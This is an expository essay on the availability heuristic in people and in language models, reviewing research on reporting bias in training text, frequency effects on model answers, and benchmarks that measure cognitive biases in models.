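The formula leaves out an effect that Anderson and Schooler found in both memory and their records. After a long gap, a word that had appeared twice in quick succession was less likely to return than one whose two appearances were further apart. A brief news story, for example, may produce a burst of headlines and then disappear. Their own equation allows for this by making a repetition fade faster if it closely follows the previous one.

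As with priorities in NARS, the items most likely to be useful are not a representative sample of the past. Someone who judged frequency by activation would put the two items in the example in the wrong order. The same scheme can account for the importance of extreme events if some memories are more valuable to retrieve than others. Ranking memories by p × G would then favour those with large consequences, much as ranking by p × |u| does.

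### When forgetting improves accuracy

The shortcuts described so far save time but lose some accuracy. But ignoring information can also make judgements more accurate. The recognition heuristic, for example, is a rule for deciding which of two things, such as cities, is larger. If a person recognises only one, they choose that one. This works when people hear more about larger cities.

Suppose a quiz asks which city is larger in every possible pair from 100 cities. When a player recognises only one city in a pair, that city is larger 80% of the time. When they recognise both, they use other knowledge and are right 60% of the time. When they recognise neither, they guess.

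| Cities recognised | Pairs with exactly one recognised | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 25 | 38% | 62% |
| 50 | 51% | 68% |
| 75 | 38% | 67% |
| 100 | 0% | 60% |

A player who recognises every city does worse than one who recognises half of them, because the first player can never use the recognition heuristic. This is true only if recognition is a better guide than the player's other knowledge. If that knowledge were also right 80% of the time, the player who recognised every city would do best.

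Forgetting can move a person from the bottom row of this table towards the middle. In simulations first published in 2005, Lael Schooler and Ralph Hertwig built the heuristic into ACT-R and found that some forgetting made its answers more accurate. *How Smart Forgetting Helps Heuristic Inference* (Schooler, Hertwig and Herzog, 2012) presents a later version of this work. In *How Forgetting Aids Homo Ignorans*, Schooler calls forgetting a "performance-enhancing device" for this heuristic. People tend to forget the names they rarely encounter first, and these tend to belong to smaller cities. A person recognises everything if they forget too little and nothing if they forget too much.

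When a person recognises both cities, they can use the fluency heuristic and choose the one whose name they retrieve faster. Schwikert and Curran (2014) give the example of someone who recognises both Boston and Tulsa but retrieves Boston faster, and so judges it to have more people. Forgetting can help here too, by making small differences in retrieval time larger and easier to notice. In ACT-R, retrieval time is inversely proportional to the strength of a memory (the sum inside the logarithm). If two names take 0.1 and 0.2 seconds to retrieve, and both memories fade to a fifth of their strength, the times become 0.5 and 1 second, so the difference grows from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds.

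Unlike NARS, a version of ACT-R that uses the fluency heuristic relies on ease of retrieval, as the women in Schwarz and colleagues' experiment did. This version would also get the homicide question wrong if news coverage made homicide faster to retrieve than diabetes.

### Whether almost any behaviour can be called optimal

Lieder and colleagues call their method resource-rational analysis. Researchers specify what a mental process is for and what operations and resources the mind has, derive the best strategy within those limits, and compare it with what people actually do. If the two do not match, they revise their assumptions.

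One objection to the last step, which also applies to defences of NARS, is that researchers can choose the limits to fit the mistakes. In the breakdown example, the average estimate would be 26% if people imagined two trips and 1.4% if they imagined ten. Lieder and colleagues estimated the number of imagined outcomes from the data, and the best value ranged from one to ten, depending on the experiment and the version of the model. People may well imagine more outcomes when the stakes are higher, but the model has no rule that sets the number in advance.

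Lieder and colleagues accept much of this criticism. Imagining an outcome may take so little effort that people ought to imagine many more, which would make their biases much smaller than they are. Without a separate measurement of that effort, they conclude only that the biases could be resource-rational in principle.

The best defence of the model is that its predictions can fail. Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths published an early version in 2014, in *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making*, before the experiment on events of 2015. They therefore predicted the correlation between extremity and overestimation rather than building the model to fit it, although rarity could also explain the correlation. Other predictions failed. In some published experiments, the model predicted that people would always choose the gamble with the higher expected value, but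 their choices depended on distortions of probability unrelated to how extreme the outcomes were.

Lieder's doctoral thesis, *Beyond bounded rationality* (2018), reduced the room for adjustment in another way, with an automatic method that derives the best heuristic from a description of the task and the mind's limits. For choices between several gambles, the method produced a previously unknown heuristic that people turned out to use often. Measured against such heuristics, people's decisions were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. This suggests that the standard would not fit every possible behaviour, though the 88% figure still depends on the assumed penalty for thinking.

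The objection has less force for computer programs, because engineers can measure how long each sample takes. They can give two programs the same amount of time, let one draw typical cases and the other extreme ones, and see which makes better decisions. A program can also store the weight of every case it draws. If it then reports a frequency from the raw count, it makes an error it could have avoided with almost no extra computation.

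## Where availability comes from in language models

A language model has no record of how its training text came to be written, so it cannot correct for the selection as a sampling program can with its stored weights. Benchmarks such as *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) measure how often models make availability errors, but we cannot tell the cause from an error rate. It may be the text, how a network learns from it, the prompt or later training.

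### Predicting words and estimating frequencies

In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, a language model receives the start of a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word or part of a word. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next in the text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty.

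The penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. In 2013 Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, reported phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. If these were the only two ways to continue a sentence, a perfect predictor would give "late" a probability of 94%. Suppose that people are in fact late 20% of the time. A model that used the true rate would have an average penalty of 1.53, compared with 0.23 for a model that matched the text, so training would push it away from the truth. (Some of these phrases must be about the hour, as in "it was late", so the real skew is smaller.)

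A model can learn both true death rates, from mortality tables in its training text, and how often news stories mention murder. Which one affects its answer depends on the question and its wording. But pretraining compares the model's output only with text that people wrote.

### Text over-reports the unusual

Gordon and Van Durme use the term reporting bias for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In their counts, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed". They also compared American crash figures for 2006 with mentions of crashes in web text.

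| Vehicle | Crashes in 2006 | Mentions in the text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The text covers more years and countries than the crash figures, so the table is useful mainly for comparing rows. Someone who judged frequency by mentions would think plane crashes were more than twice as common as motorcycle crashes, but motorcycles crashed about 1,200 times as often as planes.

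Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people leave out what their readers expect, so they may mention that a man has one leg but seldom that he has two. People also write more about what they value, so a report on a forest fire mentions the homes it destroyed but not the chipmunks. They also leave out unusual but trivial facts, such as a scratch on someone's arm. The resulting text is rather like a sample drawn by Lieder and colleagues' utility-weighted sampling, which favours outcomes with high stakes, but it lacks the weights needed to correct for that bias.

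Early language models reproduced this skew. "Green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books, and RoBERTa, a model from 2019, ranked green as the most likely colour of most bananas. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) collected people's judgements of objects' colours so that researchers could compare models with something other than text. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) used these judgements for 521 objects. Choosing the colour that most often preceded an object's name in books was right for 36% of them, and RoBERTa was right for 38%. Google's much larger PaLM reached 65% after seeing five worked examples. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, it reached 81%, compared with 44% for the book counts.

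Large models therefore don't simply reproduce how often words appear together. Liu and colleagues asked about the colour of "most" bananas, and they suggest that large models may have learned how people use "most", which seldom appears with an unusual colour. Skewed text can still contain enough other clues for a model to answer correctly.

Scale helps less when people leave the information out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models trained on images with captions. People rarely mention in a caption that a cat is to the left of a dog. Kamath and colleagues searched captions for relevant words, checked samples by hand, and estimated that only 0.1% of the roughly two billion captions in LAION describe spatial relations in a usable way. The word "black" appears in 3.2%. On tests of spatial relations, counting, negation and time, open-source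 models scored on average 54 points below people. Larger models and more data of the same kind did not close the gap, but captions written under instructions to include the missing information did help. The finding concerns images, and a model trained on text can learn about left and right from many other sources.

For judgements of frequency, distortion is probably the more common problem, and it can affect topics where nobody would expect it. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, asked six models to rate press freedom in 180 countries and compared the ratings with an index based on expert assessments. DeepSeek rated 71% of countries lower than the experts did, and ChatGPT rated 97% lower. (The paper's abstract gives 93% as the highest figure.) The models' ratings fell furthest below the experts' for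 countries with the freest press.

Loaiza and colleagues suggest that free journalists publish many stories about threats to press freedom, while authoritarian governments suppress such stories. This would be a clear case of availability, but they did not examine the training text. If the models compressed their ratings towards the middle of the scale, the ratings would also fall further below the index for freer countries. Reporting bias does not explain why five of the six models rated their home countries relatively generously, with DeepSeek rating China nearly 20 points out of 100 above the index.

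*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) has a similar gap in its evidence. It found that models separated possible events from impossible ones better than likely events from unlikely ones. It suggests this is because people write a lot about unlikely events and almost nothing about impossible ones.

### Common answers come more readily

Even if text reported everything in proportion to how often it occurs, a model might still favour whatever appeared most often in its training data. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that one can predict a language model's errors from the problem it was trained to solve. Because that problem is predicting text, a model should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

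"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The beginning is roughly right, but GPT-4 replaced the correct sentence with a more fluent one.

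Training models to reason step by step reduced the effect without removing it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. When o1 formed acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, it scored almost 100% on both tasks but used far more tokens on the rarer, second-letter one. The number of tokens reflects how hard the search was, but these tests do not show that o1 used it to judge by ease, as people do.

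Both models are now old, and a newer one could decode the cipher by running a few lines of code. Code helps less with recalling facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, a model with public training data, through its training. The more often a fact appeared in the data, the more likely OLMo was to recall it correctly, and this relationship emerged early and grew stronger.

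When a model cannot recall the right answer, it may give a more common one instead. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six older models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia had a page on it. Depending on the subject, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones.

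The lower end of that range is weak evidence, since a wrong answer picked at random from the same pool would be more popular than the right one about half the time. For films, the typical wrong answer was much less popular than the true director. The effect is clear for birthplaces, where ChatGPT's wrong answers concentrated on a small set of well-known cities. But more players come from large cities, so a large city is a sensible guess when one knows nothing about a player. The mistake is to be confident in a guess based only on this base rate.

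The models were confident in their wrong answers, giving them an average probability of 0.765. When ChatGPT named the wrong performer for a song, its confidence tended to be higher if more Wikipedia articles mentioned the song and that performer together, with a correlation of 0.66. The correlation was 0.50 for films and close to zero for birthplaces. Ni and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the words in the answer, so it is closer to how easily the model produces an answer than to a separate judgement of whether the answer is right. People who read it as the chance of being correct are themselves relying on availability, because they are judging an answer by how easily the model produced it.

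Observations like these cannot separate the effect of a fact's frequency from the effects of everything else that makes it well known. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, therefore trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. Pairs of statements shared most of their tokens but had different endings, and one kind was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. They then gave the models the start of a rare statement and measured how often the models produced the common ending, relative to how often the models produced it when it was correct.

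This error rate, R, rose with the logarithm of the ratio P between the common and rare statements:

R = α log(P / P_c)

Here α and P_c are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount to the error rate. If the error rate were 20% at a ratio of 2 to 1 and 30% at 4 to 1, it would be 40% at 8 to 1. The researchers built the training data entirely from true statements, so misinformation cannot explain the errors. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models on ordinary language. One task was to end "Action speaks louder than" with "thoughts" instead of the familiar "words".

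### Familiar names

People in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment could tell how many flowers or novelists they could name before naming them. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found a related signal inside language models. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler patterns, and found patterns that indicate whether the model recognises something such as an athlete or a film.

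The signal affects what the model does. By strengthening particular patterns, the researchers could make a chat model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They had found these patterns in the base model, before it was trained as a chat assistant, and concluded that chat training had repurposed an existing mechanism.

A model's recognition of a name is a poor guide to whether it has learned a particular fact about what it names. A film's title may appear thousands of times in the training data without its editor's name ever appearing. If recognising the title is enough to stop the model from declining to answer, it will produce some name anyway, probably a common one.

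The experiment shows that artificial recognition can cause a model to invent answers, but not how often natural familiarity does. Ni and colleagues' results offer some evidence that familiarity has only a small effect on confidence. Among wrong answers about films, confidence correlated only weakly (about 0.05) with the popularity of the film itself, after controlling for the other measures of popularity. However, this test could not show whether familiarity had made the models more willing to answer at all.

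### Order and repetition in the prompt

Even when a prompt contains all the evidence a model needs, leaving nothing to recall, the model's answer can depend on how the evidence is arranged. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose between pairs of items, then reversed the order within each pair. The reversal changed 30% of GPT-4o mini's choices, 56% of Llama 3.3's and 66% of Qwen2.5's. In multiple-choice questions about opinions, the three models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance.

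This is a preference for what comes first, whereas human availability usually favours what is recent. There is less evidence that models favour recent items. *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, by Zaroukian, mentions earlier studies in which a model had to continue a sequence and heavily favoured certain common items from the prompt, often the most recent ones. Zaroukian's own experiment tested the effect of repetition. GPT-4o mini saw the results of 100 coin flips or 100 draws of a ball, with one outcome making up 70 of them, and had to predict the next ten. It chose the more common outcome 81% of the time for coins and 84% for balls. Choosing it 70% of the time would have matched the record, while always choosing it would have maximised the number of correct predictions.

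When Zaroukian listed the results one by one, the model usually summarised them first, often wrongly. One summary gave 62 black balls and 48 white ones, a total of 110. A model that cannot count the cases in front of it has to estimate their frequency another way, perhaps from an overall impression of which word appears most. Running a program to count them would avoid the problem.

Models also favour certain answers for reasons unrelated to the prompt. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that models asked for a number between 1 and 100 choose 37, 42 and 73 too often, and that they have trouble giving answers in requested proportions. This matters when using a language model as a sampler. If a researcher asks a model to imagine 100 typical patients and counts how many have diabetes, the count will reflect the model's tendency to favour certain answers as well as anything it has learned about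 diabetes.

### Pretraining and later training

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on instructions paired with good answers. Many then train it further to produce answers that people prefer. Either step could add a bias or bring out one that was already there.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning. They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one containing a biasing element, such as an irrelevant number. Models with the same instruction data should have similar biases if the biases come from the instructions, whereas models with the same pretraining should if they come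 from pretraining.

Pretraining mattered more than instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues used a silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are tight and well separated and about 0 when they overlap completely. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. The pattern appeared again in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. Even 0.104 is low, so models with the same pretraining still differed a good deal.

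But before fine-tuning, the models showed very little bias on the three measures for which Itzhak and colleagues give both figures. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Positive scores indicate the human-like bias and negative scores the reverse.

| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
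|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining creates a latent bias and that fine-tuning makes it visible. In support of this view, most models kept the direction of bias typical of their pretrained model for the certainty effect and valid arguments, even when fine-tuned on the other model's instruction data. But a latent bias that appears only after fine-tuning is hard to distinguish from one that the two stages produce together. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so "pretraining" here includes the network's design as well as its training text. The result still suggests that developers should not expect changing the instruction data to remove most biases.

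Fine-tuning can make models rely more on word frequency. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. The models tended to succeed when word frequencies favored the right answer and fail when they favored the wrong one. Models fine-tuned for this kind of task depended on frequency even more.

Itzhak and colleagues did not test training on human preferences, which usually relies on a reward model, a separate network that learns to score answers as people would. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the scores that ten reward models gave to single words with how common those words are in English. When the prompt asked for the best thing, all ten gave higher scores to more common words. Positive words are also more common, and after the researchers controlled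 for this, only two models still showed the effect. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, seven models showed it before this adjustment and eight after. The researchers suspect that the preference for common words comes from the language models on which developers build reward models. If so, preference training could reinforce an effect of pretraining. Huang and colleagues attribute the preference for first options to preference training itself, but they did not compare models before and after it.

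### Learned inference

One account of how training produces such errors comes from psychology. In *A Theory of Learning to Infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) proposed that people learn from experience to go directly from a problem to an approximate answer, instead of working out every probability afresh. Computer scientists call this amortised inference, because the work of learning is spread over all the later answers. If the learning network has limited capacity, it will do better on the kinds of problem that are most common in its experience than on rare ones.

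Suppose a small network learns to solve problems like the one about the Blue and Green cabs, but has room to use only one of the two numbers, the base rate or the witness's reliability. In its training problems, base rates lie between 45% and 55%, while reliability varies from 60% to 95%. The network will learn to answer with the witness's reliability, which in these problems is always within five percentage points of the correct answer. Given the original problem, with 15% Blue cabs and a witness who is right 80% of the time, it will answer 80%, as people did, instead of the correct 41%.

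If a second network is trained on problems where base rates vary from 5% to 95% but every witness is right only 50% to 55% of the time, it does best by relying on the base rate. It will answer 15% to the same problem. The two networks have the same design but make opposite errors. Dasgupta and colleagues proposed that this explains why people sometimes neglect base rates and sometimes give new evidence too little weight. They found that changing the mix of problems changed whether people underused the base rate or the new evidence.

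A language model that answers at once also relies on a mapping it learned in training, so it may be open to the same errors. A model that first writes out the calculation for the cabs is less exposed to them, because it only needs to have learned the individual steps. Evidence on how limited capacity affects text prediction is still indirect. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) compared a small version of OLMo 2 with one 13 times its size, using the larger model's predictions as a stand-in for the truth. Among contexts of similar estimated frequency, the small model did worse on the more ambiguous ones, where many words could plausibly come next. It also matched the larger model closely on many rare contexts, so rarity alone does not make a prediction poor.

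### Copying people or finding the same shortcut

When a model makes a human-like error about frequency, it may have copied the judgements of people who made that error in writing. It may instead have learned accurately from a skewed record, as a careful reader of crime reports might. Or it may have developed a shortcut because its capacity is limited. If a model overestimates deaths from homicide relative to diabetes, for example, researchers could test these explanations by retraining it in different ways, because each explanation predicts different results.

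| Change in training | Copied judgements | Skewed record | Limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove people's mistaken estimates but keep the news stories | Error shrinks | Error remains | Error remains |
| Match the news stories to actual deaths but keep the mistaken estimates | Error remains | Error shrinks | Error may remain |
| Use the same text and a larger network | Error remains | Error remains | Error shrinks |

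Itzhak and colleagues' finding fits all three explanations, because pretraining supplies the judgements, the record and the network. Zhang and colleagues' finding is more informative because their artificial statements contained no human judgements. The models still replaced rare answers with common ones, so they don't need to copy at least this part of availability from people.

The effect of model size is less consistent. PaLM's accuracy on colours rose from 44% to 65% between its smallest and largest versions, which suggests that the smaller versions relied on a shortcut and that the training text contained enough information to do better. But Zhang and colleagues found that larger models replaced rare answers with common ones more often, the opposite of what would happen if limited capacity caused these errors. The researchers suggest that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently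 and so merge rare statements into common patterns. If they are right, some of these errors come from generalising too readily, and building bigger models will not remove them.

Retraining a large model is expensive, but researchers could run a cheaper test on existing ones. They could describe two invented diseases in a prompt, one with dramatic case histories and one with a larger number of dull ones, and ask which is more common. The model cannot copy anyone's estimate for an invented disease, so if it picks the dramatic one, it has a general tendency to judge dramatic things to be more common. Only training a model on text without such judgements would show whether it learned this tendency by imitating people.

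## Tests for availability in language models

An availability test needs a true frequency to compare the model's answer with. Invented diseases provide one because the experimenter decides how common each disease is. The test also needs something that makes some cases easier to retrieve without making them more common, such as a dramatic case history, and a control condition in which the model answers the same question without it. If a model picks the wrong disease 40% of the time with the case history and 35% of the time without it, the case history accounts for only five percentage points of the error rate.

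### Adapting the famous-names experiment

Tversky and Kahneman's lists of names are a good starting point, because fame made some names easier to recall without changing how many there were. An experimenter could give a language model the names of 19 painters and 20 composers in random order and ask which group is larger, varying who is famous while the correct answer stays "composers".

| Famous group | Errors if availability is at work | Errors if the model only counts badly |
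|---|---|---|
| Painters | Most | Same |
| Neither (control) | In between | Same |
| Composers | Fewest | Same |

Suppose the model wrongly answers "painters" for 70 of 100 lists with famous painters and 45 of 100 control lists. The errors on the control lists come from poor counting, and the extra 25 percentage points, nearly four times the standard error, are the effect of fame. Half of the runs should have 20 painters and 19 composers instead, in case the model is biased toward one of the two words.

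However, a model might undercount obscure composers because it handles rare names badly, even if fame has no effect on what it retrieves. Zaroukian cites evidence that language models count a word's occurrences in a list less accurately when the word is less popular. Invented names avoid this problem. The prompt could tell a long story about some of the people, chosen at random, and give one line to each of the others. The same name would then be famous in some runs and obscure in others, so its spelling could not explain the result.

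Tversky and Kahneman also measured recall separately. An experimenter could do the same with a model by asking it, in other runs, to name any ten people from the list and counting how many of them had long stories. If the stories affected the model's judgements but not which people it named, retrieval could not explain the effect.

A model that goes through the list name by name, or runs a program, should get the count right, but its quick answers may still be biased. The experimenter should therefore report results with and without step-by-step reasoning and tools.

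### An early test on BERT

In *Mind the Biases*, Lin and Ng (2023) tested BERT, a small language model from 2018. They trained it to read a sentence mentioning two drugs and fill in a blank with one of five labels. One label, Negative, means the drugs do not interact, and the other four describe different kinds of statement about an interaction. In the data, 85.2% of the drug pairs were labeled Negative.

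To measure availability, Lin and Ng made 100 dummy prompts from 20 test sentences of each class, replacing the medical terms with "N/A". They reasoned that an unbiased model could only guess at random and would give each label to 20% of the prompts. The availability score for a label is the distance from that figure:

score = | share of dummy prompts given the label − 20% |

The table shows the scores for Negative and the shares they imply. The last column gives BERT's F1 score for real interactions, which is out of 100 and falls with both missed interactions and false alarms.

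| Training examples | Score for Negative | Dummy prompts labelled Negative | F1 on real interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3 | 46% | 5 |
| 100 | 77.7 | 98% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 60% | 56 |
| 10,000 | 47.0 | 67% | 75 |
| 25,296 | 52.0 | 72% | 80 |

Lin and Ng concluded that BERT was strongly biased towards the most common label. On real sentences about interactions, Negative was also its most frequent wrong answer.

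Lin and Ng's test does not include a factor that changes how easily BERT retrieves an answer without changing which answer is correct. BERT retrieved the label Negative easily because it was common in the training data, but it was just as common in the test data. Lin and Ng varied the number of training examples, whereas a control would have varied the proportion labelled Negative.

### Thorstad's defence of the model

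The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Cognitive bias in large language models* that the evidence for many alleged biases in these models is weaker than it looks. Thorstad counts something as a bias in a model if it would be one in a person, so a model that made the mistake people usually make about the famous names would count as biased.

Lin and Ng's test is one of three cases Thorstad discusses. In the second, Wason's card-selection task, the model Chinchilla tended to turn over the card that could confirm the rule, as people do. Thorstad defends this choice with a probabilistic argument like the one given earlier for turning over the 3. In the third, code-writing models copied from a wrong partial solution placed before the problem. Thorstad points out that the partial solution was relevant, since it usually included the first lines of the correct program, and that it is reasonable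 for models trained mostly on helpful prompts to rely on what a prompt contains.

Thorstad argues that it is not a mistake in itself to rely on what one recalls, as opposed to how easy recall feels. BERT had learned that most drug pairs in its data did not interact. When a sentence offers no other information, that base rate is the best guide, and a random guess would ignore it. The 20% standard also depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If Lin and Ng had merged the four interaction labels into one, the "unbiased" share of Negative answers would have risen to 50%.

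Thorstad is right about the 20% standard. If the dummy prompts had contained no information and had come from the same mix as the training data, a model that always answered Negative would have been right 85.2% of the time, and a model that guessed at random would have been right 20% of the time. Yet the model that always answered Negative would have scored 80, the worst possible score.

Thorstad adds that BERT, if anything, relied too little on what it had learned about base rates. It is unclear from the data whether this is true, because the dummy prompts still contained clues to the right class. One prompt kept the words "competes with", which suggest an interaction, and 80 of the 100 prompts came from sentences about real interactions. A model that could work out the class from the remaining words would have labelled 20 prompts Negative and scored zero. After full training, BERT labelled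 about 72 Negative, so it must have got at least 52 of the 80 wrong.

However, BERT had no information that interactions were so common among the dummy prompts. In its training data, Negative pairs outnumbered interactions by 5.8 to 1. A clue would make an interaction the more likely answer only if it were more than 5.8 times as common in sentences about interactions as in other sentences. Without knowing how strong the clues were, one cannot say whether BERT answered Negative too often or too rarely.

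The effect of training size does not fit the argument well either. In Thorstad's account, a rational learner becomes more confident in the base rate as it sees more data, and so answers Negative more often. But the share of Negative answers fell from 98% to 60% between 100 and 1,000 examples. A hundred randomly chosen examples are already enough to estimate the base rate to within a few percentage points. Perhaps BERT fell back on the most common label while it could not yet understand the sentences, and later learned to use the clues. That would be a reasonable use of a base rate, but it does not explain why the share then rose again to 72%. (Thorstad also describes the model as GPT-3, but the models that Lin and Ng released are versions of BERT.)

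It would help to decide the matter if we measured BERT's calibration on ordinary sentences and its response to a change in the base rate. Suppose a hospital used BERT on reports of which half described interactions, and included a few labelled examples to show this. If BERT still favoured Negative as before, it would be relying on a frequency that no longer applied. Thorstad sets aside problems caused by unrepresentative training data as already familiar, but the missed interactions would be just as serious for the hospital.

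Thorstad also suggests that an apparent bias is more likely to be a reasonable response to the problem when very different systems share it. This argument is weak for language models, which may have copied people's mistakes from their training text. However, in a summary of an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad accepts that there is good evidence of framing effects in language models and calls these effects undesirable. A model shows a framing effect when its answer changes with the wording of a question.

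### A study of 45 models

Knipper and colleagues tested far more models and used situations closer to everyday life. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios to bring out eight biases: anchoring, availability, confirmation, framing, interpretation, overattribution, prospect theory and representativeness. A program filled in details such as jobs and numbers to make 25 versions of each scenario, and the researchers presented every version at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. They gave these to 45 models, some at several settings of randomness, and collected 2,887,500 responses.

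Averaged over the eight biases, the models' proportion of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model.

Thirty of the scenarios concerned availability. In one, the user is planning a trip, remembers a friend's story about a turbulent flight that ended in an emergency landing, and asks whether flying or driving is safer. "Driving" counts as the biased answer.

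On average, about 17% of the models' answers to availability questions were biased, compared with 53% for representativeness. Only confirmation bias had a lower rate, at 12%. For availability, the rate was 1.8% for o4-mini, 3.7% for GPT-4.1, 11.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Changing the randomness setting had no detectable effect.

Larger models usually gave fewer biased answers, as the Qwen2.5 family shows.

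| Parameters in the Qwen2.5 model | Biased availability answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 36% |
| 1.5 billion | 51% |
| 3 billion | 32% |
| 7 billion | 20% |
| 14 billion | 7% |
| 32 billion | 5% |
| 72 billion | 2% |

Across all the models, a straight-line relationship with size accounted for only about 9% of the variation in availability scores. This may be partly because the benefit of size levels off. Of the average improvement across the eight biases, 56% came between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Knipper and colleagues describe their 39.5% figure for models above that size inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that larger size can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", but in the conclusion they write that it can reduce bias by up to 39.5%.

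More detailed prompts also reduced availability bias, but they made overattribution worse. Overattribution means blaming someone's behaviour on their character instead of their circumstances, for example deciding that an irritable job candidate is a poor fit without asking whether something is wrong.

| Level | What the prompt adds | Biased availability answers | Biased overattribution answers |
|---|---|---|---|
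| 1 | Very little | 27.8% | 33.3% |
| 2 | Context and a clear instruction | 17.9% | 41.5% |
| 3 | A list of steps to work through | 13.2% | 47.7% |
| 4 | A description of a good answer | 12.9% | 45.3% |
| 5 | True background information | 13.4% | 46.1% |

The largest improvement Knipper and colleagues report, 14.9%, is the drop in availability bias between prompt levels 1 and 4. This figure is in percentage points, so the more detailed prompt removed over half of the biased answers. They state that more detail worsened overattribution by up to 8.8%, but the averages in their table imply a rise of 14.4 points between levels 1 and 3.

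Adding true background information at level 5 did not further improve results on availability. Prompts at levels 3 and 4 often included instructions to consider each option carefully and be objective, which may have signaled to the model that the obvious answer was wrong.

The flight question meets two of the conditions for a good test. Flying is safer than driving, and a friend's story brings an accident to mind while hardly changing the risk. But Knipper and colleagues don't describe a control version without the story. If a small model answered "driving" 45% of the time without the story and 51% of the time with it, the story would account for only six percentage points, and the rest would reflect missing knowledge about transport safety. Larger models contain more factual knowledge, so the improvement with size could reflect that knowledge as much as a weaker effect from vivid stories.

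The scoring may also make weak models look less biased than they are. Knipper and colleagues let the models answer freely, then used a program to infer which option each reply favoured from matching phrases and nearby positive or negative words. Replies unrelated to the question counted as not biased, which could help explain why the smallest Qwen model appears less biased than the next smallest.

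### Tests with a control version

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) included a control in their tests for 30 biases. Each test had two versions that differed mainly in the part meant to cause the bias. They set the tests in 200 management scenarios, such as deciding whether to continue a drug trial, and gave 30,000 tests to 20 models. In most of the tests, a model's score is the difference between its two answers, divided by the larger one.

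GPT-4o's average score for availability was 0.13, about what a model would get for raising an estimate from 52% to 60%. Its score for anchoring was 0.60. Across all the models, availability ranked roughly in the middle of the 30 biases.

These scores measure how much an answer changed, without comparing either answer with a true frequency. A change is an error only if the added information should have made no difference. For example, a manager who knows nothing about a supplier and then hears of a late delivery has good reason to expect more late deliveries.

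A low bias score can also come from erratic answers. Llama 3.2 1B had a surprisingly low average bias, but it failed to choose an option in 33% of cases. Malberg and colleagues took this as a sign that its answers might not reflect good reasoning.

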